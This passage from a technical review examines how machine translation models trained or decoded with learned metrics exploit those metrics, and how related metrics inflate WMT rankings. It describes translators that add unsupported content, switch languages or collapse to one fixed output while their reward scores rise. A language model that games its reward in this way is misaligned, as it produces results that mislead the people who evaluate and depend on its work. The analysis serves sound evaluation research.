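Over 1,414 translation directions, the full method raised LLaMAX3-8B's spBLEU from 17.3 to 19.5. The average rating from Gemini 3 Flash, a language model acting as judge, rose from 57 to 67 out of 100. spBLEU rose less for two other models, by 0.5 points for Qwen3-8B and 1.0 for TranslateGemma-4B.

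Native speakers also compared translations by LLaMAX3-8B before and after training, without knowing which was which. For Azerbaijani into Portuguese, they preferred the trained model in 42% of cases and the original in 24%, and called 34% ties. For English into Kannada, they preferred the trained model in 51% of cases and the original in 10%, and called 39% ties. This is good evidence that the whole method helped in these two directions. It does not show how much the word matching contributed, because nobody compared the full method with the version that had only the language check.

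### Retraining the reward model as the translator changes

The two checks catch known faults. In *RIVAL*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) instead update the reward model as new faults appear. They translated informal video subtitles from Chinese into English. They trained the reward model to score translations by GPT-4o above those by the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, and it did so in 99.5% of pairs.

Despite that accuracy, the reward model did not work well as a training signal. The reward kept rising as Qwen2.5-7B trained on it, but Qwen began adding content that was not in the source, and the reward model gave these additions high scores. Telling two systems apart is easier than judging quality, because any consistent difference in style is enough. The reward model's examples of Qwen's output also all came from before this training, so they became less representative with every update.

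RIVAL alternates between training the reward model to distinguish GPT-4o's translations from the translator's latest ones, mixed with some older ones, and training the translator on the updated reward. In the results below, GPT-4o rated translation accuracy from 1 to 4.

| Translator | Accuracy | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.52 | 64.03 |
| Trained to imitate GPT-4o's translations | 2.97 | 65.89 |
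| After round 1 (first reward model) | 2.69 | 65.22 |
| After round 2 | 3.28 | 66.27 |
| After round 3 | 3.06 | 66.49 |

After one update to the reward model, the translator outperformed simple imitation. Another update reduced accuracy, although the CometKiwi score rose slightly. Li and colleagues suggest that a reward based only on which translation is better leaves the translator too much freedom.

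For news and similar text, they therefore trained the reward model to predict BLEU scores as well. Without this addition, BLEU for Chinese-to-English translation fell from 28.3 to 26.7 between the first and third rounds, while CometKiwi rose from 69.9 to 73.3. With it, BLEU rose from 29.5 to 33.4 and CometKiwi from 70.2 to 73.6, so the translator could improve on the learned metric without losing overlap with the references. They did not try this on subtitles, where the only references were GPT-4o's translations.

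Three volunteers rated some of the subtitle translations, and their average scores were close to GPT-4o's. This small check supports using GPT-4o as a judge. But GPT-4o also wrote the translations that the reward model learned to prefer, so it may score translations higher partly because they resemble its own style.

### Training a model towards its own MBR choices

*Consensus Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text Generation* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2026) moves the sampling and scoring of MBR decoding into training. The model draws 32 translations of a sentence, and the reward for each is its average BLEURT score against the group. After training, the model produces one translation without the 32 samples and 1,024 comparisons that MBR decoding needs for each sentence.

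Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B were trained to translate from English into Japanese, Chinese and German. The table gives the average COMET score over the six combinations of model and target language.

| Method | COMET |
|---|---|
| Original models | 0.616 |
| GRPO with random rewards | 0.638 |
| MBR decoding | 0.711 |
| GRPO with MBR rewards | 0.719 |
| The same, without dividing by the standard deviation | 0.748 |

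About a fifth of the plain method's gain also appeared with random rewards, so that part did not depend on what BLEURT measures. Removing the division by the standard deviation helped, as one would expect if the division amplifies the metric's errors, but this variant also changed how training treats length. Results also differed between models in ways the averages do not show. With Llama, the plain method did worse than MBR decoding for Chinese and German.

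The trained model can beat MBR decoding because it is not limited to what the original model would sample. But training can also reinforce model error as well as metric error. In the train example, the worse model's samples already favour "The train has been cancelled". Training makes that wrong sentence more common, which raises its average score further. A model that always wrote it would get a perfect score of 1, because all its samples would agree.

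BLEURT was also the metric used in the training that produced the hotel reviews, and Yan and colleagues saw training collapse in two of the three directions used here, English into German and English into Chinese. Training did not collapse this time, even without a penalty for moving away from the original model. One possible reason is that near-identical samples score very highly against each other, so a universal translation would raise the score less once the model's outputs agree. The larger pretrained models may also have been less prone to collapse. The study does not test either explanation.

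Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that if the metric is misaligned with human judgement, the method may "faithfully distill these shortcomings into the policy" (the trained model). They leave human evaluation to future work, but one of their examples shows why it matters. The trained model translated "3 minutes to go..." into Japanese as a statement that something ends in three minutes.

### Which remedies make the reward more accurate

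Combining rewards reduces error when one component penalises a fault that another misses. When Yan and colleagues trained on BLEURT alone, the output for 3,003 sentences was as varied, measured by entropy, as a set of about 96 equally common translations. Adding either BERTScore or COMET to the reward restored variety to the level of human translations. The language check in the MetricX-24 study worked for the same reason. However, neither that check nor the word matching targets a wrong date, and a combined reward still misses any fault that all its components miss, as does an ensemble of metrics in decoding.

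Released systems also use combined rewards. *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes training on several scorers, including the reference-free version of MetricX-24, a model that marks errors in the style of MQM, and another that rates naturalness. The last two mark specific stretches of text, so training can penalise the faulty words instead of the whole translation.

Garcia-Estrada and colleagues used the average of CometKiwi and LaBSE, which measures how similar the source and the translation are in meaning, as the reward. The two scores had a correlation of only 0.53, so each provided information the other lacked. The combined reward improved chrF++ in all 13 languages, by up to 5 points. In a small preference test in four languages, people noticed the large gains but not the small ones. For Yoruba, however, the larger model gained just 0.12 chrF++ points while COMET fell by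 0.006. They suspect that the model was exploiting the reward, though a change that small could also be noise. Adding LaBSE would not prevent every exploit, since an untranslated copy of the source has the same meaning as the source and would therefore score highly.

Updating the scorer can reduce its error on the translator's current outputs, where accuracy matters most, but the improvement depends on how accurate the new labels are. RIVAL always labels GPT-4o's subtitle translation as the better one, so whenever the translator does better than GPT-4o, the update trains the reward model to prefer the worse translation. New human ratings would avoid this, but someone would have to collect them in every round.

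Keeping the model close to the original makes the metric's worst errors harder to reach without correcting them, much as pessimistic selection does for best-of-*N*. These studies give only weak evidence that the usual KL penalty helps. Liu and colleagues used a penalty weight of 0.01, and their model still switched to the wrong language. RIVAL's formula includes the penalty, but Li and colleagues set its weight to zero. After three rounds with the BLEU addition, their model's CometKiwi score for English into German, a direction it had not been trained on, fell from 71.5 to 68.7.

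Yan and colleagues had more success by giving 40% to 60% of the weight in training to the ordinary objective of reproducing human translations. Overlap scores held steady while learned metric scores rose. The ordinary objective keeps human translations probable, which stops the model from putting all its probability on hotel reviews, but it does not correct the errors in BLEURT.

A more cautious form of training uses the metric only to select examples. Liu and colleagues drew 32 translations of each sentence from LLaMAX3-8B, kept the one with the highest combined reward and trained the model to imitate it. This raised spBLEU to 18.8 and xCOMET to 67.3, while reinforcement learning raised them to 19.5 and 71.3. Reinforcement learning therefore had a much larger advantage on xCOMET, a learned metric, than on spBLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations. Without human ratings of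 both versions, it is unclear how much of the extra xCOMET gain reflects better translation.

Stopping early also limits exposure to the metric's errors without making the metric more accurate. Before its collapse, the model trained only on BLEURT had larger gains on BLEURT, COMET and UniTE than the version anchored to human translations, although its BLEU and BERTScore had already started to fall. It is hard to know when to stop. Yan and colleagues kept the version of each model that scored highest on the metric it was trained on. For English into German, that was the version after 5,750 steps, which produced the hotel reviews. In RIVAL, stopping at the highest CometKiwi score would have kept the third round, although GPT-4o rated the second as more accurate.

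## What happens when related metrics also judge the result

Developers have good reason to distrust a metric's scores for translations if they used that metric to choose the translations or to train the model that produced them. They usually evaluate with a different metric instead, but learned metrics share so much of their training that the second often makes the same mistakes as the first.

In *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, Pombal and colleagues use the term metric interference for cases where the same metric, or a related one, is used both to shape a system's outputs and to evaluate them. Interference is direct when the metric is used to choose the output, as in MBR decoding, and indirect when it is used to train the model, either to select training data or as the reward.

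### How a second metric can confirm a false gain

Suppose metrics A and B share part of their error on each candidate, and each also has a separate error of its own. True quality, the shared error and the two separate errors vary independently across candidates, each with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 1. A decoder draws 20 candidates and keeps the one that metric A scores highest.

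Metric A's score is the sum of three equally variable parts, so this choice raises each part by 1.87/√3 = 1.08 on average, where 1.87 is the expected maximum of 20 standard normal draws. Suppose also that the greedy translation is 1.5 better than the average sample and that every metric scores it correctly.

| Measure | Chosen translation against average sample | Chosen translation against greedy |
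|---|---|---|
| True quality | +1.08 | −0.42 |
| Metric A, used to choose | +3.23 | +1.73 |
| Metric B, shares part of A's error | +2.16 | +0.66 |
| Metric C, shares none of A's error | +1.08 | −0.42 |

Metric B's score rises while quality falls, even though metric B was not used in decoding. A larger test set would only make this false gain more statistically significant.

When Kovacs and colleagues decoded with one metric using Gemini, scores on other metrics rose but human ratings did not. Tan and colleagues took the usual precaution of evaluating with metrics other than the one that chose the translations, but the learned metrics did not detect Chinese text in the Icelandic output. In the same study, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on a larger CometKiwi scored 27.8 on BLEU for English into Chinese, against 35.2 for a single sample from the original model, even though it scored better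 than the original on three other learned metrics.

### COMET decoding under other metrics

Pombal and colleagues used Tower-v2-7B, a language model specialised in translation, to measure direct interference. They drew 20 candidates per segment by epsilon sampling, ran MBR decoding with one metric at a time, and scored the results with several others. Some of the scores for English into Chinese are below. Lower is better for MetricX.

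| Decoding | COMET | xCOMET | CometKiwi | MetricX | BLEURT | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 87.22 | 87.27 | 81.23 | 1.40 | 72.89 | 43.23 |
| MBR with COMET | 88.38 | 87.95 | 81.95 | 1.30 | 72.55 | 39.75 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 87.06 | 87.61 | 81.65 | 1.29 | 74.33 | 38.91 |
| MBR with chrF | 87.15 | 86.76 | 81.16 | 1.42 | 72.78 | 43.45 |

Decoding with COMET improved xCOMET, CometKiwi and MetricX scores, while chrF fell by about 3.5 points. A developer who checked only the first three would have seen every score improve. A COMET gain of more than one point means people would prefer the better-scoring system over 90% of the time, according to a published conversion from metric gains to human preferences. Pombal and colleagues warn that this figure is probably too high under interference, because the conversion assumes that the metric did not shape the output.

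The fall in chrF does not prove that the translations got worse. A greedy translation tends to use the most predictable wording, which often matches the reference. BLEU also fell in the 2022 test of BLEURT decoding from English into German, even though human ratings improved. The true change in quality could therefore be anywhere between what COMET and chrF indicate, and only human ratings could show where.

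In one translation direction, decoding with either COMET or BLEURT slightly lowered the other metric's score. In the other three directions tested (English to German, German to English and Chinese to English), decoding with either metric raised both scores.

Ordinary correlations are a poor guide to which metrics will rise together. Across Chinese translations of the same English source text, COMET's rank correlation was 0.75 with BLEURT, 0.67 with chrF, 0.62 with xCOMET and 0.56 with CometKiwi. Yet COMET decoding lowered BLEURT and chrF and raised xCOMET and CometKiwi. A correlation reflects both the correct judgments and the errors that two metrics share, and only the shared errors create a false gain. Choosing the evaluation metric with the lowest correlation is therefore not a safe rule.

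The problem also occurred when a language model was the judge. For Chinese-to-English translation, the researchers ran MBR decoding with Prometheus 2, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to grade text. The average grade it gave rose from 3.54 to 4.06, but COMET fell from 81.58 to 80.78. Decoding with InstructScore, another model of this kind, also raised its own score and lowered COMET.

### The sentences behind the disagreement

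Average scores do not show whether COMET decoding changes every translation a little or some translations a lot. Pombal and colleagues therefore started from the 7-billion-parameter Tower with greedy decoding and compared two ways to improve on it. The first switched to the 70-billion-parameter Tower and kept greedy decoding, so no metric affected the choice of output. The second kept the smaller model but used MBR decoding with COMET.

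With the larger model, COMET and chrF changed in the same direction for more than 70% of segments. With COMET decoding, they did so for about 63%, and in roughly 33% COMET rose while chrF fell. The metrics disagreed only a little more often than with the larger model, but nearly all the disagreements were now of this kind. Where chrF did not change, COMET rose by almost two points on average.

Not all of these segments contain errors, and some may be good paraphrases that COMET scores correctly and chrF scores too low. When money for human rating is limited, they are still the obvious ones to rate, because the two metrics agree on most of the others.

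The study then compared COMET scores with human scores for English–Chinese entries from WMT24. GPT-4 represented systems that had not used COMET, and a 70-billion-parameter Tower system represented those that had used it for MBR decoding. For each segment, the researchers calculated how far each system's COMET and human scores differed from those of four other entries that had not used COMET. The relationship between the two differences shifted in the same way as before. For the same advantage in human scores, Tower had a larger advantage in COMET than GPT-4 did.

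That result is more informative than the comparison with chrF because human raters do not penalise a paraphrase merely for differing from the reference. But it compares two models. COMET might give Tower's style higher scores even under greedy decoding, so we cannot attribute the shift to MBR decoding alone.

### Weaker interference through training data

Filtering training data with a metric had a smaller effect. The same study trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on 80,000 sentence pairs from a pool of 10 million, chosen at random or by the highest scores on CometKiwi, xCOMET or MetricX. The three metrics selected almost entirely different pairs.

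For English into Chinese, each metric scored the model trained on its own selection highest. The paper presents this as a general finding, but in the other three directions xCOMET scored the model trained on CometKiwi's selection highest. For English into German, training on xCOMET's selection instead of random data lowered chrF from 50.8 to 39.6 and COMET from 69.3 to 65.5. Here, real differences between the training sets seem to have outweighed any bias towards a metric's own selection. Filtering also changes only the training data, and does not search the finished outputs for the metric's mistakes.

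### Tower at WMT24

Before the 2024 competition had any human results, the WMT organisers warned that systems that used COMET or MetricX, for example through MBR decoding, would "obtain artificially higher scores" (*Preliminary WMT24 Ranking of General MT Systems and LLMs*, 2024). The automatic ranking that year combined MetricX and CometKiwi. Professional annotators then rated the systems with Error Span Annotation (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, 2024).

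*Adding Chocolate to Mint* reports that the Tower entry, which used COMET for MBR decoding, ranked first in all 11 language pairs by automatic metrics but not by human judgement. Neither metric in the automatic ranking was the version of COMET that had chosen the translations, so related metrics inflated the result.

In some languages, however, the metrics did not overrate Tower against its main rivals. The paper reports soft pairwise accuracy, which compares how confidently human ratings and metric scores rank one system above another. A value of 1 means that the ratings and scores agree on which system is better and with how much confidence. The table gives this accuracy for Tower against three strong rivals: GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

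| Language pair | CometKiwi | chrF |
|---|---|---|
| English–Czech | 0.996 | 0.019 |
| English–Russian | 0.985 | 0.036 |
| English–German | 0.754 | 0.344 |
| English–Japanese | 0.301 | 0.699 |
| Japanese–Chinese | 0.212 | 0.788 |

Since the learned metrics ranked Tower clearly ahead of all three rivals, an accuracy near 1 means that people did too. This was the case for Czech and Russian, where chrF put the systems in the wrong order. For Japanese, and for Japanese into Chinese, chrF was closer to the human judgments. A metric can rank a system wrongly even if it had no influence on that system, so replacing the learned metrics with chrF would have corrected some rankings but made others wrong.

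### Predicting what the score would have been

Pombal and colleagues propose a correction called MintAdjust. It estimates the score COMET would have given a translation if COMET had not helped to choose it.

1. Take translations that no metric helped to choose, such as Tower's greedy output.
2. Score them with COMET and with several other metrics: chrF, CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX in the main experiment.
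3. Train a model to predict the COMET score of each segment from the other scores. The study used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, in this case 1,000.
4. Score the competing systems' translations with the other metrics, and use the predicted COMET scores in place of the real ones.

If decoding raises COMET by two points but leaves the other scores unchanged, the prediction will not include those two points. The method needs no human ratings, but its user has to know which metric interfered.

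The next table shows how well each method agreed with human ratings at WMT24 in comparisons between Tower and other systems. The system columns give soft pairwise accuracy. The segment columns show how often the method matched the human verdict when comparing two translations of the same segment.

| Method | All systems | Strong systems | Segments, all systems | Segments, strong systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
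| COMET | 0.8277 | 0.6775 | 0.4955 | 0.4458 |
| xCOMET | 0.8199 | 0.6476 | 0.4968 | 0.4510 |
| MetricX | 0.8219 | 0.6522 | 0.4868 | 0.4385 |
| MintAdjust | 0.8278 | 0.6846 | 0.4956 | 0.4551 |

The correction raises average accuracy over uncorrected COMET by 0.0001 across all systems and by 0.0071 among the strong ones. Larger changes for individual language pairs cancel out in the overall average. For example, accuracy rose by 0.055 for English into Japanese but fell by 0.098 for English into Ukrainian. More than half of the gain among strong systems came from Japanese into Chinese, where accuracy was still only 0.27 after the correction. With 11 language pairs and no confidence intervals for the averages, a gain this small could easily be chance.

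More surprisingly, the first three rows show that COMET ranked Tower against the other systems at least as accurately as xCOMET and MetricX did, even though COMET had been used to choose Tower's translations. Switching to xCOMET or MetricX, the usual precaution, would not have made these system-level comparisons more accurate.

This also suggests why the correction achieves so little. Three of its four inputs are learned metrics, and COMET decoding raises their scores too. In the worked example, predicting metric A from metric B could remove the error specific to A, but not the error the two metrics share. Some versions did better. The best, trained on every system available to the organisers with only reference-based metrics as inputs, raised overall accuracy to 0.8656. Its advantage would probably shrink in a new competition, because it was the best of 18 versions compared on the same test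 data.

### WMT25: a wider mix of metrics, and another over-ranked system

For 2025, the organisers changed the automatic ranking, AutoRank. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* describes it as an equally weighted average of five scores, rescaled so that very poor systems have less influence. Three scores come from the learned metrics MetricX-24, xCOMET and CometKiwi. The other two come from the language models GPT-4.1 and Command A, acting as judges. Their prompt, GEMBA-ESA, names the target language, so that fluent text in the wrong language should no longer score well. The organisers hoped the judges would also reduce the bias towards systems that rerank with metrics, but some teams had already used GEMBA as a training reward.

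Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter model, came first by AutoRank in every human-evaluated language pair except English into Bhojpuri. It was trained with GRPO on rewards from a larger xCOMET and from GEMBA with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that this training may explain why people ranked the model lower.

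The human scores below use the 100-point Error Span Annotation scale. The ranking includes the human translation, and a range of ranks means that statistical tests could not separate the systems within it.

| Language pair | Human rank of Shy-hunyuan-MT | Its human score | Best system's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Chinese | 2–4 | 88.2 | 88.4 |
| English–Russian | 2 | 80.2 | 83.4 |
| English–Icelandic | 5 | 63.2 | 77.6 |
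| English–Japanese | 8–12 | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 11–16 | 3.2 | 77.0 |

Of the 15 language pairs the system won by AutoRank, people placed it in a tie for first in only two, English into Italian and English into Korean. It was still very good for its size. Among entries that met the competition's limits on size and openness, it was in the top group for 10 language pairs, and for Chinese it outscored much larger models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

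Any system that ranks first on an imperfect measure will tend to rank lower on a better one, for the same reason that the top candidate in a large pool tends to have an inflated score. Interference is therefore not the only cause of such drops. AutoRank used only chrF++ for English into Maasai, and Shy-hunyuan-MT also ranked first there, although people ranked it sixth.

The Egyptian Arabic result reflects an error that the metrics make even without tuning. Many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, and annotators rated those translations close to zero. CometKiwi scored AyaExpanse-8B, a general language model, at 0.596 and GPT-4.1 at 0.534, while the annotators gave them 2.0 and 77.0. As a judge, GPT-4.1 gave its own translations 84.1 and those of Shy-hunyuan-MT 75.0, but all three learned metrics scored Shy-hunyuan-MT higher, by enough to keep it in first place.

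### Where the language-model judges helped

The English-to-Czech results show more clearly what the two new judges contributed. Laniqo, a 9-billion-parameter system, used MBR decoding and quality estimation. MetricX scores are negated in the table, so higher is better in every column.

| System | Human | xCOMET | CometKiwi | MetricX | GPT-4.1 as judge | Command A as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
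| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.7 | 0.574 | 0.633 | −6.2 | 91.5 | 83.8 |
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 87.1 | 0.639 | 0.658 | −5.5 | 89.4 | 83.7 |
| Claude 4 | 79.6 | 0.522 | 0.606 | −7.9 | 83.0 | 78.6 |
| Laniqo | 66.1 | 0.608 | 0.643 | −6.5 | 69.9 | 67.3 |

All three learned metrics scored Laniqo above Claude 4, although people rated Claude 4 13.5 points higher than Laniqo. Among the Czech entries, only Shy-hunyuan-MT had a higher xCOMET score than Laniqo. Both language models ranked the four systems in the same order as the human ratings. Their judgments lowered Laniqo to about level with Claude 4 in the combined ranking, but the human ratings placed it further behind.

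A single annotator provided the Czech ratings, so the exact gaps may reflect one person's standards. But strictness alone is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 20 points between Laniqo and Gemini, since the same person rated both.

### Removing the tuned systems

The WMT25 organisers also tested how much tuned systems reduce a metric's measured accuracy. Lavie and colleagues calculated each metric's soft pairwise accuracy on all the systems, then on only those unlikely to have used metrics in training or decoding. Most of this second group were general language models and public translation services.

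| Metric or judge | All systems | Systems unlikely to be tuned |
|---|---|---|
| COMET | 0.709 | 0.770 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.711 | 0.756 |
| CometKiwi | 0.526 | 0.551 |
| Translation-only metric | 0.572 | 0.684 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.786 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 0.849 | 0.840 |

COMET's accuracy rose while chrF's barely changed, so the gap between them shrank from 0.080 to 0.016. Tuned systems therefore account for most of COMET's disadvantage in ranking whole systems that year. The test did not cover single segments, where chrF also ranked above the trained metrics.

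The metric with the biggest gain in the table reads only the translation, not the source or a reference. The organisers include it as a check on the other metrics, so systems are unlikely to have been tuned to it. Tuned systems probably increased its errors by writing in a way that several learned metrics overrate, whatever the source text means. Removing systems also changes which comparisons remain, and an easier set could raise some scores too. But chrF and GPT-4.1 were stable, which suggests that this was not the main cause.

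On this evidence, Lavie and colleagues advise developers not to evaluate versions of a system with any metric used in training it. The Tower and Laniqo results show that this advice should also cover related metrics.

*WMT26 General MT shared task* (Kocmi, 2026) announced nine new language pairs and added instructions on how to translate each text. The task description (WMT, 2026) again specifies human evaluation. The instructions could also cause metrics and human evaluators to disagree, because a metric given only the source and the translation cannot check whether a system followed the instructions.

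### What a competition cannot separate

Unlike most decoding experiments, competitions provide human ratings of many independently built systems, across many languages, on new texts. These ratings can show that an automatic ranking is wrong, but not how much of the mistake comes from decoding or training with a metric, because the systems also differ in their underlying models, size, training data and handling of long documents.

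Using metrics to choose translations does not always lead to a lower human rank. Two WMT25 entries, Algharb and Wenyiil, used MBR decoding and quality estimation, as Laniqo did. Kocmi and colleagues report that Algharb came first in the human evaluation for English into Chinese, ahead of three systems that AutoRank had placed above it. For English into Ukrainian, Algharb and Wenyiil tied for first with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Algharb's scores may also have been inflated, but by less than its competitors' scores, or its translations may have had strengths that the metrics missed.

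A fall in rank does not mean that the metric made the translations worse. Human raters might have scored Shy-hunyuan-MT lower if it had never trained on xCOMET, but the competition did not include an untuned version. The WMT24 organisers also lacked Tower's greedy translations, so they could not measure how COMET decoding had changed their quality. Measuring the metric's effect would require the same annotators to rate both versions of one model, as in the Gemini study.

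The organisers also use AutoRank to choose which systems people rate. In 2025, they usually chose 18 per language pair. They took the top eight that met the limits on size and openness, then the highest-ranked of the rest. The systems they didn't choose kept their automatic rank as the official result. A system that the metrics overrate can therefore take the place of a better one, and the human evaluation will not reveal the mistake because nobody rates the better system.
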